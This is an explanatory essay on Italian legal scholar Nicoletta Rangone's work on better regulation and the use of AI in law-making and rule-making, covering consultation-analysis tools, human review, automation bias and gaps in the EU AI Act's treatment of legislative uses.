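# Nicoletta Rangone on artificial intelligence and better regulation

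## From better regulation to AI: Rangone's work up to 2022

Nicoletta Rangone is an Italian legal scholar who studies the quality of rules. She examines how parliaments, ministries and regulators write them, what they find out beforehand about the likely effects, and whether anyone later checks if the rules worked. She is professor of administrative law, which governs what public authorities may do and how they must do it, at LUMSA University in Rome. Since 2022 she has also asked how public bodies should use artificial intelligence when they make and review rules, and whether the European Union's own rules on AI are well made.

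Both questions grow out of better regulation, a policy she worked on long before she turned to AI. According to LUMSA University's *Chair holder* page, she worked for the Italian competition authority before she entered academia. She has also worked on regulatory reform for the World Bank, several Italian ministries and regulators, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies and recommends good practice. From 2016 to 2019 she ran a course on the EU's approach to better regulation under the Jean Monnet programme, which funds university teaching about the EU. From 2019 to 2022 she held a Jean Monnet chair in the same subject.

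### Better regulation and its tools

Better regulation means improving rules through public consultation, impact assessment and the review of rules already in force (stock review). For example, a health ministry that wants restaurants to post their latest hygiene grade at the door could hold a consultation, publishing the plan and asking restaurant owners, consumer groups and inspectors what they think. An owner might point out that a kitchen graded badly in January and repaired in February would keep the bad grade until the next inspection.

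In the impact assessment, the ministry compares its options before deciding. It could change nothing, invite restaurants to post the grade, or require them to. For each option, it estimates the cost to restaurants, the extra work for inspectors and the likely fall in food poisoning. Some years later, in a stock review, officials check whether the grades changed anything and whether a newer rule now requires the same information. If it does, they amend or drop the grading rule.

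These tools can serve both law-making by parliaments and rule-making, the adoption of general rules by governments, agencies and regulators. But parliaments have mostly worked on good drafting and left impact assessment to the regulators. Rangone wants both lawmakers and rule-makers to use all the tools.

She also helps to apply it in Italy. In November 2023, LUMSA University's *Prof. Nicoletta Rangone, expert for the Italian Impact Assessment Scrutiny Board* (2023) announced her appointment to the board, known as NUVIR, which had begun work that January. Its five experts serve for four years. They check the quality of the assessments that national administrations make before and after adopting a rule, help to set the method, and train officials. They also estimate the social and economic effects of a proposal when the legislative department of the prime minister's office asks. A decree guarantees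 the board's independence of judgement, although the board reports to the head of that department.

The post matters for her argument because impact assessment is one of the tasks she thinks AI could help with, and a missing or thin assessment is one of the faults critics can find in a law on AI. She writes about both points as someone who examines real assessments. However, she was appointed after her first essay on AI in rule-making, so the post did not influence that essay.

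### What makes a rule effective

These procedures are worth the trouble only if the rules work. *Making Law Effective* (2018), her article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, examines what it means for rules to work. In it, she complains that legal scholars have traditionally cared about the law in the books and shown little interest in what happens once a rule is in force.

In *Making Law Effective*, Rangone separates formal from substantive effectiveness. A rule is formally effective when people comply with its text, and substantively effective when it also produces the result its makers wanted. A rule can be formally effective without producing that result. For example, when financial advisers disclose a conflict of interest as required, their clients may trust them more because they take the disclosure as a sign of honesty. The "four-eyes" rule is meant to curb corruption by having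 two officials handle what one could handle alone, but in research Rangone cites, people working in pairs were more likely to act corruptly than people working individually. Civil servants can also respect a ceiling on gifts and still accept flattering invitations to lecture at prestigious conferences.

For Rangone, an effective rule must achieve a properly identified goal openly, accountably and "at lowest feasible cost", and give people reason to expect that it will keep working. She sees a rule that fails as simply a burden on citizens, firms and the administration.

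Achieving this depends mostly on knowing why people obey. People may comply with a rule, break it, or comply "creatively", as when a firm inflates its reported research spending to collect a tax credit. Their choice depends on fines and inspections, but also on conscience, what other people do, and whether the inspector seems fair. Rangone wants to combine deterrence with kindness because the two depend on each other. People stop complying voluntarily when they see others break the law with impunity, but she also cites tax research in which audits raised compliance only up to a point. Beyond that point, audits lowered compliance because taxpayers came to see the authority as excessive and unfair. The timing of inspections also matters. Taxpayers tend to believe that nobody will check them twice in a row, and an inspector can correct that belief by returning soon.

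Rangone continued to write about trust. The earlier essays on The Regulatory Review's *Nicoletta Rangone* page include a call for regulators to use methods that build trust, above all in a pandemic.

In the 2018 article, Rangone proposed a "cognitive-based impact assessment". Ordinary assessments are usually based on the assumption that people act by weighing costs and benefits. Under her proposal, regulators would first examine what motivates the particular people a rule addresses. Before introducing a reward for whistle-blowers, for example, they might find that some officials would report corruption out of conscience, and then examine how much an offer of money would weaken that motive. She wrote that neither the EU nor any national government then used such assessments systematically, and admitted that they would require new expertise and considerable political will.

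The proposal relies on other people's experiments, not all of which have proved reliable. One of her examples is an official form that people sign at the top instead of the bottom, which is supposed to make them more honest. In 2021 the journal that had published the underlying study retracted it over fabricated data. The distinction between formal and substantive effectiveness does not depend on that study, but the retraction shows the danger of designing a rule around a single experiment. It also supports Rangone's recommendation to test such devices before adopting them.

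### Eleven Italian administrations

Her first large piece of work on AI was *L'impiego di sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nelle pubbliche amministrazioni italiane* ("The use of artificial intelligence systems in Italian public administrations"), a study with Chiti and Marchetti (Chiti, Marchetti and Rangone, 2022). As part of a project at Astrid, an Italian think tank, they invited eleven administrations to four seminars between May 2021 and January 2022, and asked how each acquired its AI systems, what it used them for, and who oversaw them. The participants were four independent authorities (the Bank of Italy, the stock market regulator Consob, the energy regulator Arera and the communications regulator Agcom), three central government bodies (the Ministry of Justice, the Revenue Agency and the social security institute INPS), and four cities (Venice, Milan, Padua and Trento).

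The Bank of Italy and Consob mostly built their own tools, partly for secrecy. The bank's financial intelligence unit was developing machine learning, software that learns patterns from data, to measure the risk of money laundering. The data were so sensitive that the unit could not share them in readable form even with the bank's own IT department. Venice instead held a tender for a control room to follow traffic in the city, and the winning company installed 80 cameras to watch the canals. The city and the company discussed the privacy risks only once the contract was under way.

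INPS had been using data mining and machine learning to search for contribution fraud since 2005, and INPS and the Revenue Agency ran chatbots for the public. The Bank of Italy used AI to process customers' complaints about banks, and Agcom used it to look for hate speech online. On rule-making, Chiti and colleagues mention only that Agcom and Arera might one day use AI to process replies to consultations. So when Rangone began to write about AI in rule-making, her own fieldwork had given her many cases from supervision and enforcement but almost none from rule-making itself.

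The answer to their last question alarmed the researchers, who put it under the heading "Human Out of the Loop". The administrations tested whether a tool produced good results, but they had no settled legal rules on who supervised it, who could overrule it, or what that person needed to know. In the cities, any such supervision would have fallen to the private companies that ran the platforms. Yet Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, had already held that an official must be able to check the machine, correct it and if necessary stop it. One encouraging exception was a system for monitoring wholesale energy markets that Arera shares with the EU's energy agency. Its users check suspicious cases by hand in several stages and update the model when they find errors.

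Eleven hand-picked bodies are a small sample, and Chiti and colleagues concede that the group is not representative and that the answers may be incomplete. They add that their verdict might have been milder if they had separated software that follows fixed rules from software that learns. Still, the administrations were describing themselves to professors of administrative law, and they would probably have mentioned good arrangements for human oversight if they had them.

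### The essay of December 2022

Rangone presented these findings to an international audience in an essay for The Regulatory Review, *A Regulatory Reboot Cannot Neglect Artificial Intelligence*. It appeared in a series on the OECD's *Regulatory Policy Outlook 2021*, a report on how countries make and manage their rules.

She begins with disclosure, which matters to her because nobody can challenge the use of an AI system in court without knowing that it exists. People often learn that a government uses AI from a press release or a lawsuit. She knew of only three broad inventories: a 2020 survey of American agencies, a 2004 Australian exercise and the Italian mapping. None of these was official and comprehensive. She cites Helsinki as a model because the city keeps a public register in which residents can look up each AI system, the data it uses and its risks.

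Italy has since made limited progress on this point. In autumn 2024, the government's digital agency, AgID, contacted 142 central administrations and national public service operators (AgID 2025). Of the 108 that replied, 45 had started work with AI, on 120 projects in all. Only about a fifth of the projects had indicators for measuring their effects. The survey provides the official count that was missing in 2022, but it gives only aggregate figures and leaves out cities.

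Fantoni and Rallo (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale nel settore pubblico*, then studied 21 administrations individually, using questionnaires and focus groups, as part of a working group that included Rangone. Marchetti and Rangone (2026), commenting on the results in *Intelligenza artificiale e PA*, credit the administrations with caution. Most prefer chatbots and preparatory tools, and so far seem not to have used machine learning in decisions about individuals. But information about these systems is still hard to find on official websites, so the complaint of 2022 holds, at least for Italy.

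The essay then turns to a gap in the law. Legislators had begun to regulate AI in decisions on individual cases and in enforcement. France, for example, has since 2016 required its agencies to disclose when they used an algorithm to reach a decision. But the legal position of AI in rule-making was unclear. Rangone overstates one detail, though the error doesn't affect her point about this gap. She writes that the EU's proposed AI regulation, like its data protection law, prohibited fully automated decisions on individual cases, with some exemptions. As she and her co-authors had described it in the mapping, the proposal required human oversight of high-risk systems rather than prohibiting such decisions.

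She thought the gap would matter soon because using AI to help set rules seemed to her just as feasible as using it to help enforce them. AI could support drafting, including "rules as code", where officials write a rule both in ordinary legal language and in a form that a computer can process. It could also help to review old rules, and sort complaints and consultation replies to show regulators where a new rule is needed. Most of her examples are peripheral to rule-making, such as the Bank of Italy's complaints system and the US Food and Drug Administration's monitoring of products on the market, which it uses to update its rules and guidance. These examples show that AI can supply rule-makers with information, but they are much weaker evidence that it can draft or review rules.

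Her criticism of the OECD is narrow. She acknowledges that the *Outlook* discusses AI. One chapter covers its benefits and pitfalls in risk-based regulation, where authorities concentrate on the most likely and most serious harms, and another introduces rules as code. But she found the treatment of pitfalls too brief, given the damage that automated decisions had already done in several countries, and she wanted a fuller account of how AI could help or harm rulemaking. She asked the OECD to study what its members were already trying and to turn the lessons into recommendations.

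Although the OECD cannot bind anyone, Rangone argues that it matters because its advice often prepares national reforms. Her example is its guidance on inspections, which she says led some Italian regions to use AI to choose whom to inspect. Lombardy has an algorithm that ranks food businesses by risk, and in 2022 it won a prize in a contest organised by Rangone's own Jean Monnet chair. She asserts in a single sentence that the OECD's guidance led to the regions' use of AI, and gives no evidence for it.

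## AI at each stage of a rule's life: the work of 2023 and 2024

In her 2022 essay, Rangone asked the OECD for a fuller account of how AI could help or harm rule-making. She provided one herself in *Artificial intelligence challenging core state functions* (Rangone, 2023), which covers what AI could do and what could go wrong at each stage of a rule's life, from the first proposal to the review years later. Until then, scholars had mostly studied the stages separately. For example, specialists in drafting and specialists in regulation both worked on machine-readable rules but hardly ever cited each other.

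*AI for regulation and the (EU) regulation of AI* (Rangone and Megale, 2024) covers many of the same topics with newer examples. Luca Megale is a research fellow in administrative law at LUMSA. Rangone wrote the parts on consultation, impact assessment and the review of existing rules.

### Drafting

Software can already correct a drafter's grammar and legal citations. In the US House of Representatives, text analysis shows members how an amendment would change a bill and how the bill would change existing law. Rangone expected large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to turn legal jargon into language citizens can follow.

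Her warning comes from the Italian Senate, where two senators of the Northern League tabled about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. An algorithm had produced them by making tiny changes to wording and punctuation. The Senate has since experimented with a clustering tool that groups similarly worded amendments so that officials can deal with them together. Megale, who wrote the drafting part of the 2024 chapter, points out a weakness in such tools. Two amendments can share nearly all their words and still have different effects, as when one changes "may" to "must".

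Rangone attributes the flood of amendments to the same technology as language models. But the senators' program predates those models and only had to vary existing text, so obstruction on this scale was easy without them.

She concludes that drafting needs careful human supervision, with or without AI, because a drafter has to weigh different solutions as well as apply rules of style.

### Rules as code

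Rules as code, the double format for people and computers, appeals to someone who wants rules to work because it makes officials write clearly. A computer can then look for contradictions between rules and test a change before anyone votes on it. The French National Assembly's LexImpact tool analyses the effects of amendments to tax law. A drafter who wants nobody's taxes to rise could have a computer generate thousands of imaginary taxpayers and check whether any would pay more.

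Automated enforcement runs into trouble when a rule is unclear. EU law sets rest periods for lorry drivers, and police use software to read the device that records their driving and may fine them on the spot. Researchers whom Rangone cites found that many of these automatic verdicts were wrong, mainly because the regulation is unclear. Even "one week" can mean any seven days or a period that starts on Monday. The programmer has to pick one meaning, although interpreting the law is normally the courts' job.

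Some rules are clear but too crude. Rangone's example is an age limit for commercial pilots, which a computer can apply easily but which may ground the most experienced pilots. AI could assess each pilot's risk instead, though errors or bias in the data could lead to unfair decisions. Other rules, such as a duty to act in "good faith", have no obvious translation into code. She also fears that officials will simplify rules merely to make them easier to encode.

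She therefore wants the double format only in selected areas. Road traffic law is a good candidate, and a regulator could try it in one sector first. Her case rested partly on translation taking too much time for a busy parliament, which is less of a concern now that models write code quickly and officials could spend their time checking it. Her objection that some rules depend on judgement still holds.

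### Algorithms that set rules

In two of Rangone's cases, the law lets an algorithm set the rule itself. Under a 2015 EU regulation, electricity market operators use algorithms to set prices and allocate capacity on the connections between market zones. During the pandemic, Italy regularly assigned its regions or municipalities colours according to their risk, and each colour brought different restrictions on businesses and daily life. Rangone calls the Covid system AI, but her description would also fit a fixed formula applied to health data.

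The public could, at least in theory, comment on the rules that introduced these algorithms, but not on a particular price or colour. Rangone therefore wants the public to be told in the original consultation that an algorithm will set the rule, why, and what the risks are.

In a set of slides titled *Revolutionary Impact in Life-Cycle of Rules*, Rangone (2023) rated such delegation as useful only for measures that leave no discretion. Electricity prices fit that condition fairly well, since the price can be calculated once the law has defined the aim. The colour bands fit it less well, because someone had to decide how much illness justifies closing a restaurant.

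Rangone makes two arguments about AI that writes whole laws, and one is now out of date. For that one, she quotes a 2022 conference paper by Daniel Lovric, who expected AI drafts to be "very rough" and to contain "fundamental flaws". That may have been a fair view of the models of the time, but Megale's part of the 2024 chapter already includes a case from Brazil, where Porto Alegre's city council approved an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

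Her other argument is about who makes political choices, and it applies even to a good draft. Whoever writes a rule decides whom it binds, what they must do and what happens if they don't. In a democracy, those decisions belong to elected legislators and the bodies they empower. Better drafts make this problem worse, because a busy legislator has less reason to rewrite them and may adopt choices that nobody in parliament has discussed. Rangone's partial answer, taken from the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, is that people can set the goals, reject the machine's proposal or switch the machine off. These controls only help if someone looks for the political choices in the draft.

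### Consultation

Governments hoped that online consultation would be cheaper and involve more people. It brought in many more comments, but mostly from well-organised firms and few from citizens and small businesses. Rangone thinks AI can help with both the volume of comments and the imbalance in who sends them.

AI can sort public comments when there are too many to read. In 2014, Italy's education ministry used language software on 270,000 comments about a school reform. AI can also rewrite a citizen's story in the technical language that regulators take seriously. However, Rangone saw that companies could use the same technology to mass-produce comments, and that officials would find such campaigns almost impossible to recognise.

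Comments can change a rule, so errors in handling them matter. *DOCKET* (2026) used language models to classify US federal agencies' replies to comments on their rules. It found that agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, agreed partly with another 11% and disagreed with 35%. Agencies also adopted some commenters' wording in the final rules. The researchers warn that any language model used in this process will distort the record if it doesn't preserve the differences between stakeholders.

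The European Commission sorts replies with a tool called DORIS+. As Rangone and Megale describe it, the tool works in six steps:

1. It collects replies from EUSurvey, the Commission's online questionnaire system, and from the Have Your Say portal.
2. It separates replies with text from those that only tick boxes, and counts the identical ticked answers.
3. It divides the text replies into batches of 1,000, or of 10 when they have attachments that need translation.
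4. It identifies the language of each reply and translates it into English.
5. It picks out key phrases, names and topics, and rates the writer's attitude.
6. It displays the results as charts on a dashboard for officials.

The European Commission's *Data Oriented Services (DORIS) glossary* lists only four possible ratings for step 5: positive, negative, neutral and mixed. The Commission's *DORIS+* page lists Amazon's commercial text-analysis service among the components, and this service presumably does the rating. Errors are possible, since the translation may lose a nuance, and a reply that complains about dirty rivers may be rated negative even though its writer supports the proposed rule. The Commission warns that repeated phrases can distort the totals, but Rangone notes that it does not say whether staff or software remove them.

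Her main worry is that software will group together people who disagree. In an invented example, the Commission proposes that online shops must check the identity of their sellers, and 100 firms reply. Forty support the proposal as it stands. Another 25, all small firms, support it but want an extra year to prepare. The remaining 35 want the Commission to drop it. The small firms and the opponents both write about costs and deadlines, so the software puts them in one group of 60, labelled "worried about the burden". An official who reads the summary will think that most firms oppose the rule, although 65 of the 100 support it.

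Removing duplicates can have the same effect. If the 40 supporters all sent the same letter and the software counts it as one reply, only 61 replies remain, and the 35 opponents become a majority of 57%. People disagree about whether 40 identical letters should count as 40. Rangone reports that most American observers consider mass comments useless or even harmful, while a few defend them as a source of local knowledge. The Commission's guidelines suggest analysing campaigns separately, which at least keeps them visible.

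Rangone has also looked for misgrouping in real consultations. *Mining EU consultations through AI*, which she wrote with Fabiana Di Porto, Paolo Fantozzi and Maurizio Naldi, analyses 830 responses to EU consultations on the proposed AI Act, Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act. One method compared the words that respondents used, and the other compared meanings. The Commission had treated small and medium-sized companies as one opinion group, but their responses had little in common in any of the three consultations by either method. The same was true of citizens and consumer associations in the consultation on the Digital Services Act.

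The researchers conclude that such tools can reduce misgrouping, and they want the Commission to adopt a consistent, repeatable method. The result gives the Commission good reason to check its groups but doesn't prove they were wrong, because two firms can express the same position in different words. Differences in language do sometimes reflect different concerns, though. In The Regulatory Review's *Analyzing Language to Identify Stakeholders*, Di Porto describes an earlier study in which firms of different sizes understood terms such as "gatekeepers" differently.

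The software also needs checking. Many programs represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, offer a way to test whether embeddings capture the distinctions that matter most to experts in a field. Without a check like this, a regulator that replaced its own grouping with the software's might remove some errors but introduce others.

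In the 2024 chapter Rangone also considers using AI to identify groups missing from a consultation. The UK's Policy Lab developed a system that shows which groups are underrepresented while replies are still coming in. She warns that it may misjudge who is missing, or lead officials to seek out the same groups repeatedly. She also discusses a British study of 91 people's views on AI in consultations. Members of the public were generally comfortable with AI but feared that it would misread slang and spelling mistakes. Organisations cared more about quality than speed, and some doubted that slow analysis was the real cause of delays.

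### Impact assessment

Rangone, who has scrutinised impact assessments for the Italian government since late 2023, is more cautious about using AI in them. An authority uses an assessment to help justify a rule, so others must be able to see the data and repeat the analysis. The assessment must also identify causes. If towns where restaurants post their hygiene grades have less food poisoning, the grades may be responsible, but those towns may also have more inspectors. A ministry cannot determine from the correlation alone whether requiring grades elsewhere would help. Programs trained on past data may also fail to account for new risks, firms that have yet to enter the market, and changes in how people behave.

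Even perfect predictions would leave a choice between values, since one option might protect jobs or the environment but reduce competition. Rangone thinks people must decide which result is preferable, how the machine should value things such as human life and air quality, and how thorough each assessment should be.

That leaves AI with supporting work, such as finding studies and data or checking whether an option duplicates an existing rule. Rangone seems to have changed her mind about using AI to estimate the paperwork a rule creates. In 2023 she wrote that officials with a calculator could easily do this, and in her slides she answered "No" to whether AI was useful for it. A year later she described with evident interest two attempts to use AI for such estimates. Germany's statistical office is combining the texts of laws since 2012 with its records of their compliance costs to train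 a system that predicts which paragraphs of a draft will change those costs. In Portugal, a system has learned to highlight paragraphs that create administrative burdens. Both fit her principle because they direct officials to a passage and leave them to judge whether the burden is worthwhile.

Her suggestion for comparing options fits her 2023 argument less well. She proposes combining AI with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method that scores each option against weighted criteria. AI can calculate the scores, but choosing the weights means deciding, for example, how much jobs matter compared with clean air. Under that argument, people would have to set the weights.

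### Stock review

Old rules pile up, and most regulators don't have enough staff to read them all. AI can search them for outdated provisions, overlaps and wrong cross-references. Rangone also sees an advantage in AI's lack of attachment to the rules, since the regulator that reviews a rule is often the one that promoted it and tends to find that it works.

It can have other biases, however. RegData, a dataset developed by American researchers, measures regulation by counting words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited". Rangone objects that a count of obligations is misleading unless it also covers the words that lift them. For example, a rule might require every shop to file a yearly report. If the ministry then exempts small shops but adds that they "must" tick a box to claim the exemption, the count of obligations rises from one to two, even though most shops now have less to do. Coglianese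 and two colleagues addressed this problem by also counting words such as "exempt", "except" and "waive".

Whoever designs the count can also build in a preference for fewer or more rules. Consultation might expose that preference, but it may not take place. Rangone cites an example from the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services began a pilot project called "AI for deregulation". The department later issued a "Regulatory Clean Up Initiative" rule without first inviting comments, and disclosed that it had used AI but almost nothing about how. Rangone argues that people must decide what counts as a restriction and whether it is justified, and must publish those decisions. Repeal always requires a substantive judgement, because two rules seldom overlap completely.

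Her 2024 ideas for using AI to evaluate whether old rules work are more speculative, and she admits she knew of hardly any real uses. AI might simulate what would have happened without a rule, or compare a rule's language with current discussion to see whether the rule is still relevant. The simulation would need causal knowledge, which in 2023 she thought AI lacked, and the comparison might show only that a rule is old.

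### The framework and the problem of human review

Rangone combines these conclusions in a framework for public use of AI. At the design stage, lawyers and computer scientists should decide which tasks belong to the machine and which to people. For example, the software may flag two overlapping rules, but only an official may propose a repeal. People must then be able to check and change the results, for instance when a cost-benefit analysis neglects small firms.

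Rangone found that the EU's existing and planned rules did not address AI in law-making and rule-making as such, so she proposed a national law. It would authorise the use of AI in rule-making and state the principles: complementary roles for people and machines, transparency, explainability, data governance and security. She preferred that authorities build their own systems, but the law would also set minimum conditions for buying them from outside, so that a supplier doesn't end up making the rules. Each regulator would adapt the principles to its work, and parliaments would adopt their own versions.

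Rangone would introduce the tools gradually. Drafting, consultation and the review of existing rules could come first. Riskier uses would start in a controlled field such as tax or public procurement, where officials would simplify the existing rules, encode them and then test proposed changes.

Rangone concedes that human review is the weak point. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which is called automation bias, but they can also reject a useful system after seeing it make a mistake. She therefore wants to set roles in the design rather than rely on later checks. However, a design that requires an official to approve a result cannot ensure that the official reads it.

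The UK government has since tested this kind of arrangement on a large scale with Consult, a tool its Incubator for AI built to analyse consultation replies. According to *Consult*, a description by the UK's technology department (DSIT), the tool rates each reply's agreement with a proposal, generates topics, merges similar ones, rewords them neutrally and matches replies to them. A neutral topic such as "cost" can include replies from both supporters and opponents, so officials need to read it together with the ratings.

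Consult was introduced gradually, much as Rangone recommends. In its first live use, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, staff also reviewed all 2,000 responses by hand (PublicTechnology, *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test*, 2025). French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, gave the tool 0.76 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed themes. It ranked the themes in nearly the same order as the reviewers did.

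The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, according to the government page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. They changed the other 40%, which suggests that they did not accept the themes blindly. But their median review time was only 23 seconds, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*. A good overall ranking can also hide errors that always affect the same people, such as those who write informally.

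The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a later, larger test on a consultation about disability benefits. In it, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, and Consult agreed with the reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other. This is a strong result, and it also shows how inconsistent manual sorting is. However, the evaluators counted the changes reviewers made to Consult's answers, so the reviewers had apparently seen those answers first, and some of the agreement may be automation bias.

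The checking was much less thorough when Consult analysed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, which informed the decision to abolish the regulator, Ofwat. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reported that the tool took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking its work. If that is the total staff time, it comes to about a second and a half per response, so the experts cannot have read them all and must have relied on samples or on the themes themselves.

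The UK's Department for Transport has used a better way to measure the problem. With the Alan Turing Institute, it compared its consultation tool's results with those of people who had not seen the AI's analysis, and with those of people who could see and amend it. If agreement is much higher in the second case, the reviewers may be following the AI. Rangone's framework requires human control but not this comparison, and without it a regulator cannot easily tell whether its reviewers are correcting the software or just agreeing with it.

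## What the EU AI Act leaves out: the 2025 article with Luca Megale

In 2023, Rangone found that the EU lacked rules on the use of AI in law-making and rule-making. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, but Rangone and Megale (2025) conclude in *Risks Without Rights?* that the Act mostly did not fill this gap. An AI system that a public office uses to decide whether someone qualifies for an essential benefit is high-risk under the Act and subject to a long list of duties. A ministry that uses AI to write the rule on who qualifies has almost no duties under the Act, although the rule affects far more people.

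The article appeared in the European Journal of Risk Regulation. Rangone wrote the part on the uses and risks of AI (II) and the conclusions (V). Megale wrote the introduction (I), the analysis of the Act (III) and the discussion of remedies (IV). Most of the legal argument is therefore his, as it was in the 2024 chapter, but she adopts it in her conclusions, and the final ranking of remedies is hers.

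### Core, quasi-core and ancillary uses

In 2020 only 10% of parliaments reported using AI tools, according to figures Rangone and Megale cite in the 2024 chapter. By 2025 they could list dozens of uses in parliaments and governments, which they sorted by how close each comes to the decision. Core uses are directly part of making a law or rule. Ancillary uses support that work without affecting the content of the law or rule. Quasi-core uses fall in between, because they may only help the people who decide or may end up steering them. Rangone adopted these classes from Megale's part of the 2024 chapter, where they first appeared.

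| Class | Examples in the 2025 article | Safeguards in Rangone's conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Writing a law or amendment; finding old rules to repeal; sorting consultation replies | Oversight by experts from different fields, transparency, explainability, public data sets |
| Quasi-core | Grouping similar amendments; supporting an impact assessment | Transparency, public data sets |
| Ancillary | Transcribing debates; translating; summarising bills; predicting which committee should handle a proposal | General information to the public about each authority's uses of AI |

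Amendments show why drafting is a core use of AI, because AI-written text in an amendment can become law with less scrutiny than the rest of the bill. The Italian parliament often approves amendments in bulk, and nobody has to assess their impact. The European Parliament and the Council assess their own substantial amendments only when they consider it "appropriate and necessary".

Rangone's clearest example of a risk to a fundamental right is the use of an algorithm to find old rules to repeal. An error could lead to the repeal of a rule that gives a disadvantaged group extra help, which could violate the right to non-discrimination. Most of her other examples involve risks to something less specific, such as open debate or a fair hearing for all sides.

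For core uses, Rangone adds several safeguards to the human control and joint design in her 2023 framework. AI-generated text should cite its sources. Authorities should disclose the tools they use on consultation replies, and should use open-source software or justify any other choice. Systems should learn mainly from public data sets, such as official databases of legislation.

Taken literally, this last condition excludes ChatGPT and every other leading commercial model, because their developers train them on far more than official databases. A parliament could connect such a model to its own legal database when drafting, but that would meet only half of the condition. Rangone acknowledges that disclosure also has a drawback, because lobbyists who know how the software sorts consultation replies can write theirs to suit it.

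She is inconsistent on quasi-core uses. In part II she calls the role of humans "key", but in her conclusions she thinks transparency and public data should be enough. Part II is more convincing, because a tool that groups amendments wrongly causes harm when nobody reads the amendments in the group, and publishing a description of the tool does not prevent that.

Translation also changed class within a year. In the 2024 chapter it was quasi-core, because a lost nuance could change the content of a law. In the 2025 article it is ancillary, as is LLaMandement, a French language model that summarises bills for ministerial meetings and parliamentary sessions. The earlier view of translation seems right, because all official language versions of an EU regulation have equal legal force, so an error in one is an error in the law. Summaries also deserve more care, since a busy minister may read nothing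 else. However, Rangone wants risk to be assessed case by case, which would let an authority treat the same tool differently depending on how people use its output.

### The gap in the list of high-risk systems

The Act bans a few practices, places its main duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency from some others and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. It sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models. None of the bans covers the use of AI in law-making, and Rangone and Megale do not want such a ban because it would block useful tools.

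Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The closest to law-making is point 8, "administration of justice and democratic processes", which has only two entries. The first covers systems that assist courts and bodies for alternative dispute resolution, and the second covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. According to European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines limit the second entry to systems that are meant to influence elections or referendums and whose output people are directly exposed to. An app that recommends a party to voters meets both conditions, but a program that drafts a parking bylaw does not meet the first because it is not meant to influence votes.

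The article is right that the list omits law-making. The provider of a system used for law-making, meaning whoever develops it or has it developed, therefore need not manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs or build in human oversight. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them, but this duty does not apply to law-making either. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that even for the listed uses, the main duties will apply only from 2 December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline.

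Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation. But the new use must fall within one of the eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Megale doubts that law-making falls within any of the eight areas. He takes "democratic processes" to mean voting and participation, and considers law-making a tool of democratic government but "hardly an actual democratic process".

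This is the least convincing step in the article. An elected parliament debating and voting on a bill is a democratic process in any ordinary sense. In part II, Rangone herself quotes a Commission text on the rule of law that refers to a "democratic and pluralistic process for enacting laws". It is harder to say whether rule-making by an unelected regulator is a democratic process.

The second condition, which concerns harm to fundamental rights, looks like the bigger obstacle because most of the article's examples are about the quality of debate or democratic control. The mistaken repeal meets the condition, but few of the other examples clearly do.

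If Megale is right about Article 7, only the European Parliament and the Council can close the gap, by amending the Act after one of its periodic reviews. He proposed such an amendment in 2024. He wanted to widen "democratic processes" and have the Commission write checklists to help authorities recognise risky uses. By 2025 he and Rangone thought it pointless to propose a new approach to risk so soon after the negotiations.

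Even if the Act listed law-making as a high-risk use, a parliament could easily describe its amendment software as performing only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, which the Act exempts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this exemption, since a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement. Rangone would presumably agree, given her doubts about human review.

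### General-purpose models and open source

The provider of a general-purpose AI model must document the model and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of the most powerful models must also test those models for serious risks and protect them against attack. Megale argues that a public authority whose system builds on a model as powerful as ChatGPT's would have the same duties. This interpretation is too broad, because the Act places those duties on the company that provides the model. A city that builds a drafting tool on the model should receive the documentation from that company.

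The article is more convincing about authorities that train their own models. The duties start when a provider places a model on the market in the course of a commercial activity, and a parliament that trains a model for its own use does not do this. However, recital 97 of the Act, which the article cites, also treats a model as placed on the market when its provider puts it into service as part of its own system. The recital exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether drafting a law qualifies for this exemption, so the gap is narrower and less certain than the article suggests.

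The article also overstates the exemption for open-source software. Megale writes that the Act does not apply to such software, and mentions only in a footnote that it still covers high-risk systems and those under Article 50, which contains the transparency duties. The exemption therefore makes little difference to law-making tools. They are not high-risk, so nearly all the duties they face come from Article 50, and an open-source licence does not remove those. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, shortly before Article 50 began to apply, confirm this. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

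### A city council and ChatGPT

In 2023, ChatGPT wrote an ordinance on stolen water meters for Porto Alegre. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor behind it, revealed this on X only after the council had passed it. The Act does not cover a Brazilian council, but the same thing could happen in an EU city.

The ordinance would not make ChatGPT a high-risk system, and the city would not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. OpenAI would have duties as the provider of the model, but nobody would have to examine the ordinance. Article 50 is the only remaining provision that might apply.

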